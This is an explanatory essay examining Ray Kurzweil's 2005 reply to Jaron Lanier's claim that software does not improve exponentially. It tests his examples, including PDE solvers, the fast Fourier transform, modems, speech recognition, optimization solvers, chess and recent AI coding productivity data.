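# Kurzweil's reply to the "criticism from software"

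## What did critics say about software, and what did Kurzweil answer?

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who forecasts a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence will have surpassed human intelligence by so much that it transforms human life. He made the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (Viking, 2005) and devoted the ninth chapter to answering critics. One objection, which he named the "criticism from software", is that computer hardware improves exponentially but software does not, so faster machines alone will not bring human-level artificial intelligence (AI).

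Kurzweil's forecast starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he put forward in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). It holds that the rate of change in evolving systems, including technology, tends to increase exponentially because the products of each stage help create the next. The best-known example in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the term loosely for the growth of computing power as a whole. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, meaning how much computation, or how capable a product, a fixed sum of money buys. In 2005 he estimated that the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

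Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware that leaves out software. In the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, which matches Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. Yet Kurzweil considered software indispensable. Elsewhere in *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the "software of intelligence" is "even more critical". A machine that performs as many operations per second as a brain still needs the right algorithms, or step-by-step methods for solving problems, to do anything intelligent. Kurzweil made the same distinction in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, where he told another critic that his estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ computations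 per second for recreating the brain's functions covered "only the hardware requirement".

The criticism from software concerns a part of the forecast that the hardware curves do not settle, and AI Impacts found a gap there. Kurzweil argues that knowledge of the brain, and with it the necessary software, will grow fast, but he does not say in years how that growth compares with the growth of hardware.

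### Lanier's argument

In this part of the book Kurzweil cites only one critic, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs common among technologists, which he called "cybernetic totalism". One was that Moore's law would speed up improvements in the quality of information systems as well as growth in their quantity. Lanier did not dispute the hardware trend, and allowed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he said programmers did not seem to write much better software as their machines got much faster, and he called this the "Great Shame of computer science".

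If anything, he thought, software followed a "reverse Moore's Law": as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, programs become slower and more bloated, using up the available resources. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and language translation had improved and engineers were learning to run larger databases and networks. He claimed that the "core techniques and technologies" of software had not kept up with hardware, which is a weaker claim than that software had not improved.

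Lanier's own example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later it ran overnight, although his laptop was faster in every respect. Part of his explanation was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work needed to solve it. If the number of files and the speed of the processor both double every eighteen months, each grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years. Indexing still takes an hour if the work grows in proportion to the number of files. But if the work grows as that number raised to the power 1.5, it increases a thousandfold, and indexing takes ten hours even on the faster processor.

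Lanier also named other causes. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, creating a bottleneck. Large programs accumulate old code that newer parts must accommodate, and programmers in a hurry leave problems for those who come after them. The underlying problem was what he called "brittleness": software "breaks before it bends", so a small fault can stop an entire system. He left open whether the cause was human error or the nature of software, and thought no question mattered more for anyone who took forecasts like Kurzweil's seriously. In his *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), written after the two men spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta, he argued that the growing size and speed of computers does not prove that computer science itself is "improving exponentially".

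The complaint goes back at least to Brooks (1986), who warned in *No Silver Bullet* that software would never show "two-fold gains every two years". Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, separated the essential difficulty of software, working out what a complicated system should do, from accidental difficulties such as awkward programming languages. Removing every accidental difficulty would raise productivity tenfold only if such difficulties took up nine-tenths of the work, and he doubted that they did. He also thought software seemed slow only because hardware had improved unusually fast, with a millionfold gain in price-performance in thirty years that no other technology had matched. Niklaus Wirth, a Swiss designer of programming languages, was harsher. In "A Plea for Lean Software" (1995), he repeated the adage that software gets slower faster than hardware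 gets faster, and he blamed customers who could not tell essential features from pleasant ones. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later pressed a version of the objection against Kurzweil directly.

### The answer of 2001

Kurzweil (2001) first replied in *One Half of an Argument*, published on Edge, the website that had carried Lanier's essay. He attributed Lanier's doubts to "engineer's pessimism", the habit of people so deep in today's difficulties that they miss the longer trend. He also gave early versions of most of the arguments he would publish four years later: that complex software can be reliable, that old computers were worse than Lanier remembered, that software had become far cheaper for what it did, that programmers' productivity was growing exponentially, though with "a lower exponent" than hardware, and that the human brain would serve as a model for intelligent programs.

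Kurzweil's dates are the clearest evidence that he did not expect hardware and software to advance in step. He predicted that by 2020 a thousand dollars would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain, but that the software would "take longer, to around 2030".

Kurzweil responded only briefly to Lanier's mathematical point that few essential algorithms scale in simple proportion to the size of the problem. He answered that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so workable methods must exist and researchers could copy them. That is a fair reason to think the problem can be solved, but it does not show that programmers were getting better at solving it. The 2001 text has no section on the improvement of algorithms. Kurzweil added one in 2005, along with another on complexity.

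### The reply of 2005

Kurzweil opens the chapter by summarizing the objection as the view that software is "stuck in the mud". His full reply has seven parts, which variously use "software" to mean finished products, the work of programmers, and algorithms. Lanier wrote mostly about products and the craft of making them, so not every part of the reply addresses what he criticized.

Kurzweil first addresses the stability of software. He quotes Lanier as writing that it is "essentially impossible" to get computers to perform complex tasks in a way that is reliable but modifiable, without crashes or security breaches. Kurzweil replies that software already lands airplanes, monitors patients in critical care, guides weapons and invests billions of dollars for hedge funds, with very few breakdowns. He adds that he knows of no airplane crash caused by a failure of automated landing software.

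These examples refute the sentence as Kurzweil quotes it, but he left out Lanier's next sentence: "We can only approximate this goal, and only at great expense." Landing software that hardly ever fails is compatible with that, and Kurzweil says nothing about what such programs cost or how easily anyone can change them. Nor does he answer the point about security, although he calls software security "the decisive issue for many levels of the human-machine civilization" in an imagined conversation at the end of the preceding chapter. Lanier's complaint about security has held up. Hubert (2024), in *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)*, renewed Wirth's protest nearly thirty years later and called the state of software security "dire", blaming both the quality and the sheer amount of code. Kurzweil was right that reliable complex software exists, but Lanier had not quite denied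 it.

Lanier complained that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil invited him to try an old machine and see how "unresponsive, unwieldy, and limited" it was. He wrote that any delays generally came from new features, and that faster hardware would soon eliminate them if users froze the functions of their programs. He concluded that the old software was not better "in any qualitative or quantitative sense".

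This claim can be checked with a camera. For *input lag*, Luu filmed machines built between 1977 and 2017 and timed the delay from when a key first moved to when the finished character appeared on the screen. The Mac Observer reprinted some of his results, and the research lab Ink & Switch published a similar list based on his figures and its own tests.

| Machine | Year | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
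| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 60 |
| TI-99/4A | 1981 | 40 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| SGI Indy | 1993 | 60 |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS 9 | early 2000s | 70 |
| Custom PC with a 165 Hz display | 2014 | 50 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 100 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows 10 | 2017 | 200 |

Lanier was right on this measure. The Apple IIe, on sale when his fifteen years began, responded faster than every later machine in the table, and Luu concluded that almost every computer on the market when Luu wrote was slower to respond than common models of the 1970s and 1980s. The differences are large enough to matter because, according to Ink & Switch, people start to notice a delay of about 70 milliseconds when they tap a screen.

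Hardware also causes some of the delay. The Apple IIe checks its keyboard 556 times a second, while many modern keyboards do so only 100 to 200 times. The slowest machine in the table refreshed its display only 30 times a second. Software causes much of the remaining delay. A modern operating system passes each keypress through a series of processes, any of which may have to wait, and then holds the resulting image in buffers before showing it. The Apple does almost none of this. Luu estimated that one fast gaming PC would still need 36 milliseconds with an infinitely fast display, which is more than the Apple takes from keypress to screen.

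Kurzweil's explanation is more convincing than his denial. Luu also traced the delay to complexity, and found that much of that complexity has a benefit, such as letting a computer run many programs at once. But he also found that raw processing power does little to reduce delays from handoffs between processes, so it is doubtful that faster chips alone would have solved the problem. The dispute has little bearing on AI, because speech recognition algorithms can steadily improve even while a word processor lags behind the typist.

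The third part of Kurzweil's reply, on price-performance, relies on the example of speech-recognition packages, which became much cheaper and much more capable between 1985 and 2000. Lanier had already granted that speech recognition was better. The example still suits Kurzweil's argument better than landing software does, because recognizing speech was a task for AI, but it does not settle whether core techniques in general had kept pace.

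From his forty years of experience, Kurzweil estimated that development productivity, the amount that programmers get done, doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, twelve years would bring a fourfold gain in productivity and a 4,096-fold gain in hardware price-performance. Kurzweil correctly describes the growth in productivity as exponential, but Lanier could have used the same figures to support his own case, because productivity grows so much more slowly than hardware improves.

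Kurzweil also discusses complexity, writing that typical programs had grown in twenty years from thousands or tens of thousands of lines to millions. Lanier and Wirth saw such growth as the problem. Kurzweil concedes that a long program may be "bloated with useless information" and that there were too few data to calculate a doubling time for better measures of complexity. His main argument is that complexity alone should not stop anyone from modelling the brain, because industry already handled programs more complex than the simulations of brain regions that researchers were running.

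The sixth part, "Accelerating Algorithms", is the first to address what researchers now call algorithmic progress, a fall in the computation needed to reach the same result on the same hardware. Kurzweil cites published work on signal processing, on solving equations and on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies. He says the gains vary from problem to problem but are "pervasive". This part is the most direct reply of the seven to Lanier's claim about core techniques.

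Kurzweil called the last of these the "most important point". He wrote that there was a specific plan for reaching human-level intelligence, which was to reverse-engineer the methods of the human brain and run them on modern hardware. He expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within twenty years, down from the thirty he had allowed in 2001. He meant this plan to rebut Lanier's charge that believers in the singularity were counting on a *deus ex machina* to supply the software. Kurzweil took the phrase to mean that they would "just figure out the software" somehow. But Lanier's *deus ex machina* "has a beard" because it is Charles Darwin, and he was criticizing the hope that software would evolve by itself. Kurzweil did not share that hope, and said in the same pages that he did not expect human intelligence to emerge from one massive evolutionary algorithm.

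### What Kurzweil conceded

In 2005, Kurzweil argued that software was improving exponentially, but more slowly than hardware. In his summary of the objection, he wrote that the doubling time for progress in software is "longer than that for computational hardware". People often summarize him as claiming that algorithms improve as fast as hardware, which omits the difference in rates, a large one by his own estimates.

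Kurzweil made a second concession at the end of the part on algorithms. He wrote that hardware improvements had been "remarkably consistent and predictable", while those in software were "less predictable". He borrowed a phrase from two signal-processing engineers, Mark Richards and Gary Shaw, who described algorithmic advances as "worm-holes in development time", meaning that one new method may be worth years of better hardware, but nobody can predict when it will appear. Such jumps are a poor basis for a dated forecast, and Kurzweil relied instead on the acceleration of hardware, which he thought could be counted on: "Note that we do not rely on ongoing progress in software efficiency." He still expected better algorithms to contribute "significantly" to the computing power needed to emulate human intelligence, and he thought further gains were likely.

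Kurzweil's forecast still requires progress in software, since he said himself that hardware is not sufficient. Somebody must find algorithms that produce intelligence, and he looked to the brain for those. The forecast does not require these algorithms to become more efficient, because on his account the falling price of computation would make them cheaper to run anyway. Evidence that old algorithms became faster therefore supports his case but does not establish it. Lanier mainly doubted whether anyone would manage to write the new ones.

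## Do the examples in the book support the reply?

Kurzweil's best-documented case of an improving algorithm is the solving of elliptic partial differential equations, a problem with a forty-year history. Such an equation describes a quantity that has settled into balance throughout a region, such as the temperature inside a metal block whose surface stays at known temperatures. Engineers solve these equations to simulate microchips, oil wells, nuclear reactors and aircraft wings. A computer cannot calculate the temperature at infinitely many points, so it calculates the temperature only at the points of a grid, where each value depends on its neighbours. A grid with 64 points along each side of the block gives 262,144 equations to solve together, one for each point.

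Kurzweil writes that between 1945 and 1985 better methods cut the number of operations for this grid by a factor of three hundred thousand, a gain of 38 percent a year on constant hardware. He cites the computer scientist Jon Bentley, who took most of the history from John Rice of Purdue University. Bentley's column *Algorithm Design Techniques* lists the number of operations each method needs on a grid with N points per side. The last column below gives the values of his formulas for N = 64.

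| Method | Year | Operations | At N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 1945 | N⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| Over-relaxation, poorly tuned | 1954 | 8N⁵ | 8.6 billion |
| Over-relaxation, well tuned | 1960 | 8N⁴ log₂ N | 805 million |
| Cyclic reduction | 1970 | 8N³ log₂ N | 12.6 million |
| Multigrid | 1978 | 60N³ | 15.7 million |

Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools, repeatedly uses one equation to remove one unknown from the others. Rice (1976), in *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, explains where the seventh power comes from. The work is the number of unknowns (N³) times the square of the span over which the equations connect to one another (N²), which gives N³ × N⁴ = N⁷. Over-relaxation starts from a guess and sweeps through the grid repeatedly, moving each value towards agreement with its neighbours and deliberately overshooting. A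 sweep takes about N³ operations, and choosing the right overshoot reduces the number of sweeps from roughly N² to roughly N. Cyclic reduction combines equations to eliminate half the unknowns, then does the same with those that remain, and so on. Multigrid alternates between fine and coarse grids, because a coarse grid quickly removes errors that stretch across the whole block.

Dividing the first formula by the last gives a gain of N⁷ / 60N³ = N⁴/60. For N = 64, that is about 280,000, which Kurzweil rounds up. Over forty years, this is a gain of 37 percent a year, within a percentage point of his figure, and efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. If hardware price-performance had doubled every year, as he estimated for 2005, it would have improved by a factor of about a trillion over forty years. The example therefore agrees with his concession that software improves more slowly than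 hardware.

### A rate that depends on the grid

N⁴/60 depends on the size of the grid but not on time, so the same methods, over the same forty years, give very different annual rates of improvement on smaller and larger grids.

| Points per side | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 167 | 14% | 5.4 years |
| 64 | 280,000 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 17 billion | 80% | 1.2 years |

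A Virginia Tech course handout, *An Example of the Importance of Algorithms*, uses similar formulas to calculate running times on a machine that performs a billion operations a second. On a grid with ten points per side, elimination takes a hundredth of a second, so there is little reason to replace it. With a thousand points per side, it takes 31,700 years, while a method from 1955 takes 45 minutes. Kurzweil calls the 64-point grid "representative", and it was a typical size when Bentley wrote, but the 38 percent figure applies to that grid, not to algorithms in general.

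The improvement was not "continual" either, though Kurzweil describes it that way. By Bentley's formulas, cyclic reduction needs 48N³ operations at N = 64, the grid size Kurzweil chose, while multigrid needs 60N³. Multigrid needs fewer only above about 180 points per side. So on Kurzweil's grid the whole gain came by 1970, at an average of 67 percent a year, and the next fifteen years added nothing. Multigrid's real advantage was the wider range of equations it could solve. According to the textbook *Numerical Recipes in C*, it is about as fast as the rapid direct solvers, but they handle only special kinds of elliptic equation, while multigrid can solve general ones with hardly any loss of efficiency.

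There was also little left to gain on the simple problem. Any method has to process all N³ inputs, so multigrid is already within a constant factor of the best possible. Rice anticipated this in 1976, when he guessed that the decade to 1985 would bring only a threefold improvement on the simplest version of the problem.

The choice of starting method affects the measured gain even more. Rice lists another method as available in 1945, Gauss-Seidel iteration, a forerunner of over-relaxation without the overshoot. On a grid of 30 points per side, it needed 437 million multiplications, against 22 billion for elimination. Rice measured from this faster method when he calculated progress on the simple problem in three dimensions. Doing the same at 64 points, with his formula of 18N⁵, reduces the gain from a factor of 280,000 to about 1,200, or roughly 20 percent a year. The comparison is a little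 unfair to the later methods, since elimination solves the grid equations exactly and Rice's iteration stops at an error of a tenth of a percent, though he required no more accuracy than that of any method.

Other choices give a higher figure. For a harder problem, with curved boundaries and coefficients that vary from place to place, Rice estimated a gain by a factor of 12 billion between 1945 and 1975. That is more than a doubling every year, and he judged it larger than the gain from hardware. Much of it came from techniques that reach the same accuracy on a far coarser grid. But several entries in that history are his guesses at what somebody could have tried at the time, and he admitted that it was "difficult to 'prove'" that so much progress had occurred. Estimates of the gain in this one branch of mathematics therefore range from 14 percent a year to more than 100 percent, depending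 on the problem, its size and the method taken as the starting point.

### What Kurzweil took from the engineers

Kurzweil credits the broader trend to a manuscript that Mark Richards and Gary Shaw, the engineers who supplied his "worm-holes", submitted to a journal in December 2004. They had made their case at a workshop that September, in stronger terms than his. In their workshop paper, *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, they wrote that over long periods fast algorithms had brought exponential gains that "equal or exceed the improvements accruing from faster hardware". They used the same 64-point grid and called its rate of improvement "on par" with that of integrated circuits. They and Kurzweil can both be right about the grid, because a doubling every 2.2 years nearly matches Moore's law but is much slower than Kurzweil's figure for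 price-performance.

Shaw and Richards's account of how hardware and algorithmic progress differ is more useful than the comparison of rates. Slides from the talk, *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded DSP Capability* (2004), draw the same contrast as Kurzweil between predictable hardware and unpredictable algorithms, and add that hardware gains depend on time while algorithmic gains depend on the size of the problem. A new algorithm delivers its whole benefit at once, and the benefit is greater on bigger problems. (Shaw and Richards say loosely that the speed-up grows "exponentially" with size, but N⁴/60 grows only as a power of N.) They were also advocating algorithm research, which they argued was a cheap way to make up the difference if chip improvements slowed down, as they thought might soon happen.

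Kurzweil kept the workshop paper's point about unpredictability but dropped its claim that algorithms match hardware, so his version is more cautious. He also dropped the dependence on problem size. That was a loss, because an annual percentage makes a gain look like a function of time, which it was not, according to his own sources.

### One big step

The Fourier transform shows the difference. To find the strength of each of 1,024 frequencies in a signal of 1,024 samples, the direct method multiplies every sample by a value for every frequency, which takes 1,048,576 multiplications. The fast Fourier transform that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results. It splits each half in the same way until only single samples remain. This makes ten levels with 512 multiplications each, or 5,120 in all. That reduces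 the number of multiplications by a factor of 205, so Kurzweil's "about two hundred" is correct.

He then says, without giving a separate source, that an improved version raised the factor to eight hundred. By the usual count, splitting the samples into four parts at a time saves about a quarter of the multiplications, leaving 3,840 and a factor of only 273. A factor of 800 would allow only about 1,300 multiplications, little more than one per sample. Different ways of counting could explain some of the gap, since multiplying two complex numbers usually takes four multiplications of real numbers, but Kurzweil does not say how he counted.

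The fast transform's 205-fold gain came in a single step, so it has no annual growth rate. Averaging it over the ten years after 1965 gives 70 percent a year, and averaging it over forty years gives 14 percent, but neither figure describes actual yearly progress. Here too the gain varies with the length of the signal, from about 21-fold for 64 samples to more than 2,300-fold for 16,384. By Shaw and Richards's reckoning, the fast transform was equivalent to between one year and more than twenty years of chip improvement, depending on that length.

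Kurzweil also credits wavelets, which break a signal into more complicated shapes than sine waves, with "further dramatic increases" in efficiency. But a wavelet transform computes something different from a Fourier transform, so it doesn't produce the same result with less work. Richards (2004), in *The Second Path*, classified wavelets as new functionality rather than as a faster way of doing an existing job.

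### Modems

The fastest growth rate in this part of the chapter is for telephone modems. Kurzweil says they went from 300 to 56,000 bits per second in twelve years, which he correctly calculates as 55 percent a year. But twelve years seems too short, since AT&T was selling a 300-bit-per-second modem in the early 1960s and the 56,000-bit-per-second models arrived in the late 1990s. Over about thirty-five years, the same increase is about 16 percent a year.

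Modems are also a poor example of algorithms that need less computation. A faster modem does more computing, because it has to pack more bits into each signal and correct for the distortions of the line. Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware contributed, though he gives most of the credit to algorithms. Better methods did send more data over the same wire, but they were practical only because chips that could run them had become cheap.

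This trend then stopped at a physical limit. Claude Shannon had proved in 1948 that the maximum rate at which a channel can carry information depends on its range of frequencies and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. For an ordinary voice line, the limit is somewhere above 30,000 bits per second. The last generation of modems exceeded that limit in one direction only, by using the digital connections inside the telephone network, which carry 8,000 samples a second with about seven usable bits in each. Those connections limited the modems to 56,000 bits per second, which no better algorithm could raise. Home connections became faster when companies stopped confining data to the narrow band meant for voices. Kurzweil's modem trend had been over for several years by the time his book came out.

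### Speech recognition

Among finished products, Kurzweil relies on speech recognition. In 1985, he writes, $5,000 bought a package with a vocabulary of a thousand words, which needed three hours of training on the user's voice and could not follow continuous speech. By 2000, a $50 package had a hundred thousand words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. Price and vocabulary each improved a hundredfold, or 36 percent a year. The example in his endnote is Kurzweil Voice, which his former company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, originally developed. He can therefore speak with authority about what the products did, but he also chose his own line of work as the test case. He gives no figures for accuracy, the quality that matters most, and describes it only as "relatively poor" and "dramatically improved".

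Prices are weak evidence about algorithms, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, and a maker with a mass market can charge far less for the same code. Kurzweil says elsewhere in the book that software prices were falling even faster than hardware prices, but this need not contradict his view that software progresses more slowly.

The hardware also did not stay constant while these programs improved. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review by Raj Reddy, James Baker and a colleague, gives the greatest credit to statistical machine learning, supported by more computing power and huge collections of recorded speech. Baker had led the development of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that took fifteen years to build. According to the review, Dragon succeeded because its developers simplified known methods to get the best recognition that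 would run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, not because they had radically new algorithms with fewer errors. Each generation of machines let them do more, so the software's success cannot be separated from the hardware's.

Five years after the book appeared, the economics blog Econlib (2010) cited speech recognition as an argument against Kurzweil. It quoted the writer Robert Fortner as saying that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels", and connected this with Kurzweil's over-optimism. A reader named Mark Bahner replied that Fortner's curve, for a test on recorded telephone conversations called Switchboard, only ran to 2002, and that another curve on the same chart showed improvement until 2004. The evidence for a plateau was therefore weak even then. Within a few years deep neural networks had cut errors substantially, and Reddy, Baker and their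 colleague reported that Microsoft and IBM were approaching a new milestone on Switchboard.

Kurzweil was right to expect further progress. The way that progress happened supports his warning about unpredictability better than it supports a smooth curve. The new networks again used large amounts of data and computation.

### Programmers' output

Kurzweil estimates that programmers' productivity doubles every six years, which is growth of 12 percent a year. In support, he says that teams of three or four people finish in a few months work that twenty-five years earlier took a dozen or more people at least a year. If that means twelve people working for a year against three or four working for three or four months, productivity rose roughly twelvefold, doubling about every seven years. The anecdote agrees with the estimate, but both come from his own projects, and he doesn't name a unit of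 output.

AI coding tools have since made it more obvious that the choice of unit matters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company that had told its developers to double their output. The average number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Among the 246 developers who were active throughout, the increase was 2.3-fold. Measured this way, output per developer grew in little more than a year by as much as Kurzweil's rate would predict for six years.

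Between July 2025 and April 2026, though, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month while pull requests rose only 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company had also made merged pull requests its target, which gives developers a reason to split their work into more of them.

AI tools increase coding activity much more than they increase software releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares users of AI tools with similar non-users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan reports that the 180 percent gain led to only 50 percent more projects and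 30 percent more releases. At Kurzweil's rate, the gain in coding activity equals almost nine years of progress, and the gain in releases equals a little over two.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still perform. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort at those steps, so faster coding leaves work waiting for a person. Brooks's warning about removing only the accidental difficulties applies here too.

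## Do algorithms in general improve as fast as hardware?

In October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves renewed the software objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' outline, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they started from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Writing that software would require a deep understanding of the brain or a breakthrough in AI research, and they thought neither brain research nor AI research was moving fast enough to make this possible by 2045.

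Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book. He answered the point about software with new evidence from a December 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of senior scientists who advise the US president. Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin, had given the council the example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold gain to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

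In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that software's doubling time was longer than hardware's. Grötschel's figures show the reverse, with algorithms doubling in efficiency about every year and processors every year and a half. The council wrote more generally that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from hardware, a sentence that Sherry and Thompson later took as their starting point. People who summarize Kurzweil as saying that algorithms keep pace with hardware are closer to his 2011 reply than to his 2005 book.

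### One production plan

Linear programming is a way of making the best use of limited resources. A factory might look for the most profitable mix of products, given its machine hours, materials and storage. The problem is linear if profit and resource use both rise in proportion to the quantity of each product. The plans that stay within the limits then form a region with flat faces, and if there is a best plan, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better corners until it can improve no further.

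Grötschel's example almost certainly comes from a test by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2015) describes a production plan with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished 29.8 days later. On the same problem the 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a measured speedup of about 43,500 times over the 1988 version. The 82 years is extrapolated from the 29.8 days, multiplied by 1,000 to allow for a slower processor.

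The problem was not typical. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, puts the average gain between 1988 and 2004 at 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The gain from algorithms was thus about twice the gain from machines, rather than 43 times. The gain also depended on the size of the problem. In one family of military airlift models, it was fourfold between 1988 and 2002 with about 3,000 constraints and nearly 1,700-fold with about 115,000.

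Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard linear-programming algorithms after 2004, so the trend had been flat for about seven years when Kurzweil cited the figure.

### Twenty years of solvers

Many practical problems also require some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open. Solvers for these mixed-integer problems usually start by solving the linear program without this requirement, then split the problem into cases. They also add "cutting planes", constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

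Grötschel also gave the council a less famous figure for this field, a 30,000-fold gain from algorithms between 1991 and 2008. This one agrees with a broad test from 2007, in which Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real problems, using identical computers. He multiplied the average gains from each version to the next and got a total gain of over 29,000-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the series to 21 years, with speed doubling every 13 months, and describes this as the most algorithmic progress measured in any related field.

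Even so, the size of the gain depends on how one averages. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison of the oldest and newest versions in Bixby's test, on a similar number of problems, which found an average speed-up of only 68 times. The time limit probably explains much of the difference. The old version solved just 15 percent of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, and a problem that would have taken it a year counted as 30,000 seconds. Comparing neighbouring versions reduces that effect, but multiplying the results assumes that gains on different sets of problems can be combined.

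Koch and colleagues ran their own test of progress in algorithms and hardware since about 2001. For each problem, they ran the fastest old solver and the fastest new one on a 2019-generation processor. To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran the old code on both that processor and an 870 MHz Pentium III. Hardware had become about 20 times faster, algorithms for linear programs about nine times faster, and algorithms for mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster.

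| Test | Period | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time | Gain from hardware | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production plan (Grötschel, Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 1.0 years | 1,000 | 1.5 years |
| Average linear program (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.4 years | 1,600 | 1.5 years |
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 9 | 6 years | 20 | 4.4 years |
| Mixed-integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.4 years | 20 | 4.4 years |

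The factor of 50 understates the progress because it leaves out 149 benchmark problems that none of the old solvers could finish in a day. But developers had spent years tuning their solvers on public benchmarks, which may inflate the factor. Koch and colleagues also noticed that when a hard problem goes from unsolvable to solved, the reason is almost always better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time, and once the problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware.

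If hardware price-performance had doubled every year, as Kurzweil estimated in 2005, it would have grown about 500,000-fold in nineteen years. The solver test measured a hardware speedup of only 20-fold because it ran old code that could not use the parallel cores and graphics chips behind much of the growth in computing power. Algorithms for mixed-integer programs improved more than the hardware did for such code, but far less than the trend Kurzweil was counting on. No leading solver could use graphics chips for linear programs in 2020, but that may be changing, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions their increasingly effective use.

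### Six fields, and chess

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected data from a wider range of fields. They were logical satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. That fits Kurzweil's 2005 statement better than the figure he cited in 2011.

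Grace called her survey "a collection of first glances" and warned about selection bias, since people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, and some have a reason to. Her physics data came from a report arguing for funding large simulations, and she thought Grötschel's production plan "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". *Designing a Digital Future* (Lazowska, Graham and Shaw 2011), written by three people who had served on the council's working group, presents the council's report as an argument too, for federal spending on computing research.

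Grace's data on satisfiability show how large the effect can be. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. But in a set of examples that one researcher picked to illustrate progress, the time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The periods differ, and it is unclear what hardware was used for the second set, but she advised trusting competitions over examples chosen afterwards.

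In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used a favourite example, chess, comparing Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Fritz, a program that ran on ordinary processors and drew a match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. He wrote that Deep Fritz had only about 1.3 percent of Deep Blue's computation but played about as well because it was better at deciding which lines of play to abandon. Taken at face value, that is a nearly eightyfold gain in five years, faster than his own estimate of hardware progress. But the comparison rests on two short matches against different opponents, and Deep Blue searched with specialized chips, so the two machines' speeds are hard to compare.

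Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64 percent against an opponent. Hardware seemed to account for about half of this, though she called the estimates very noisy. The best program on one 2013 rating list was 256 points stronger than the best 2006 program with the same number of processors. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, so the gain was equivalent to about four doublings. Another of Grace's estimates was that a doubling adds 30 points or less, in which case better software was worth more than eight doublings in seven years.

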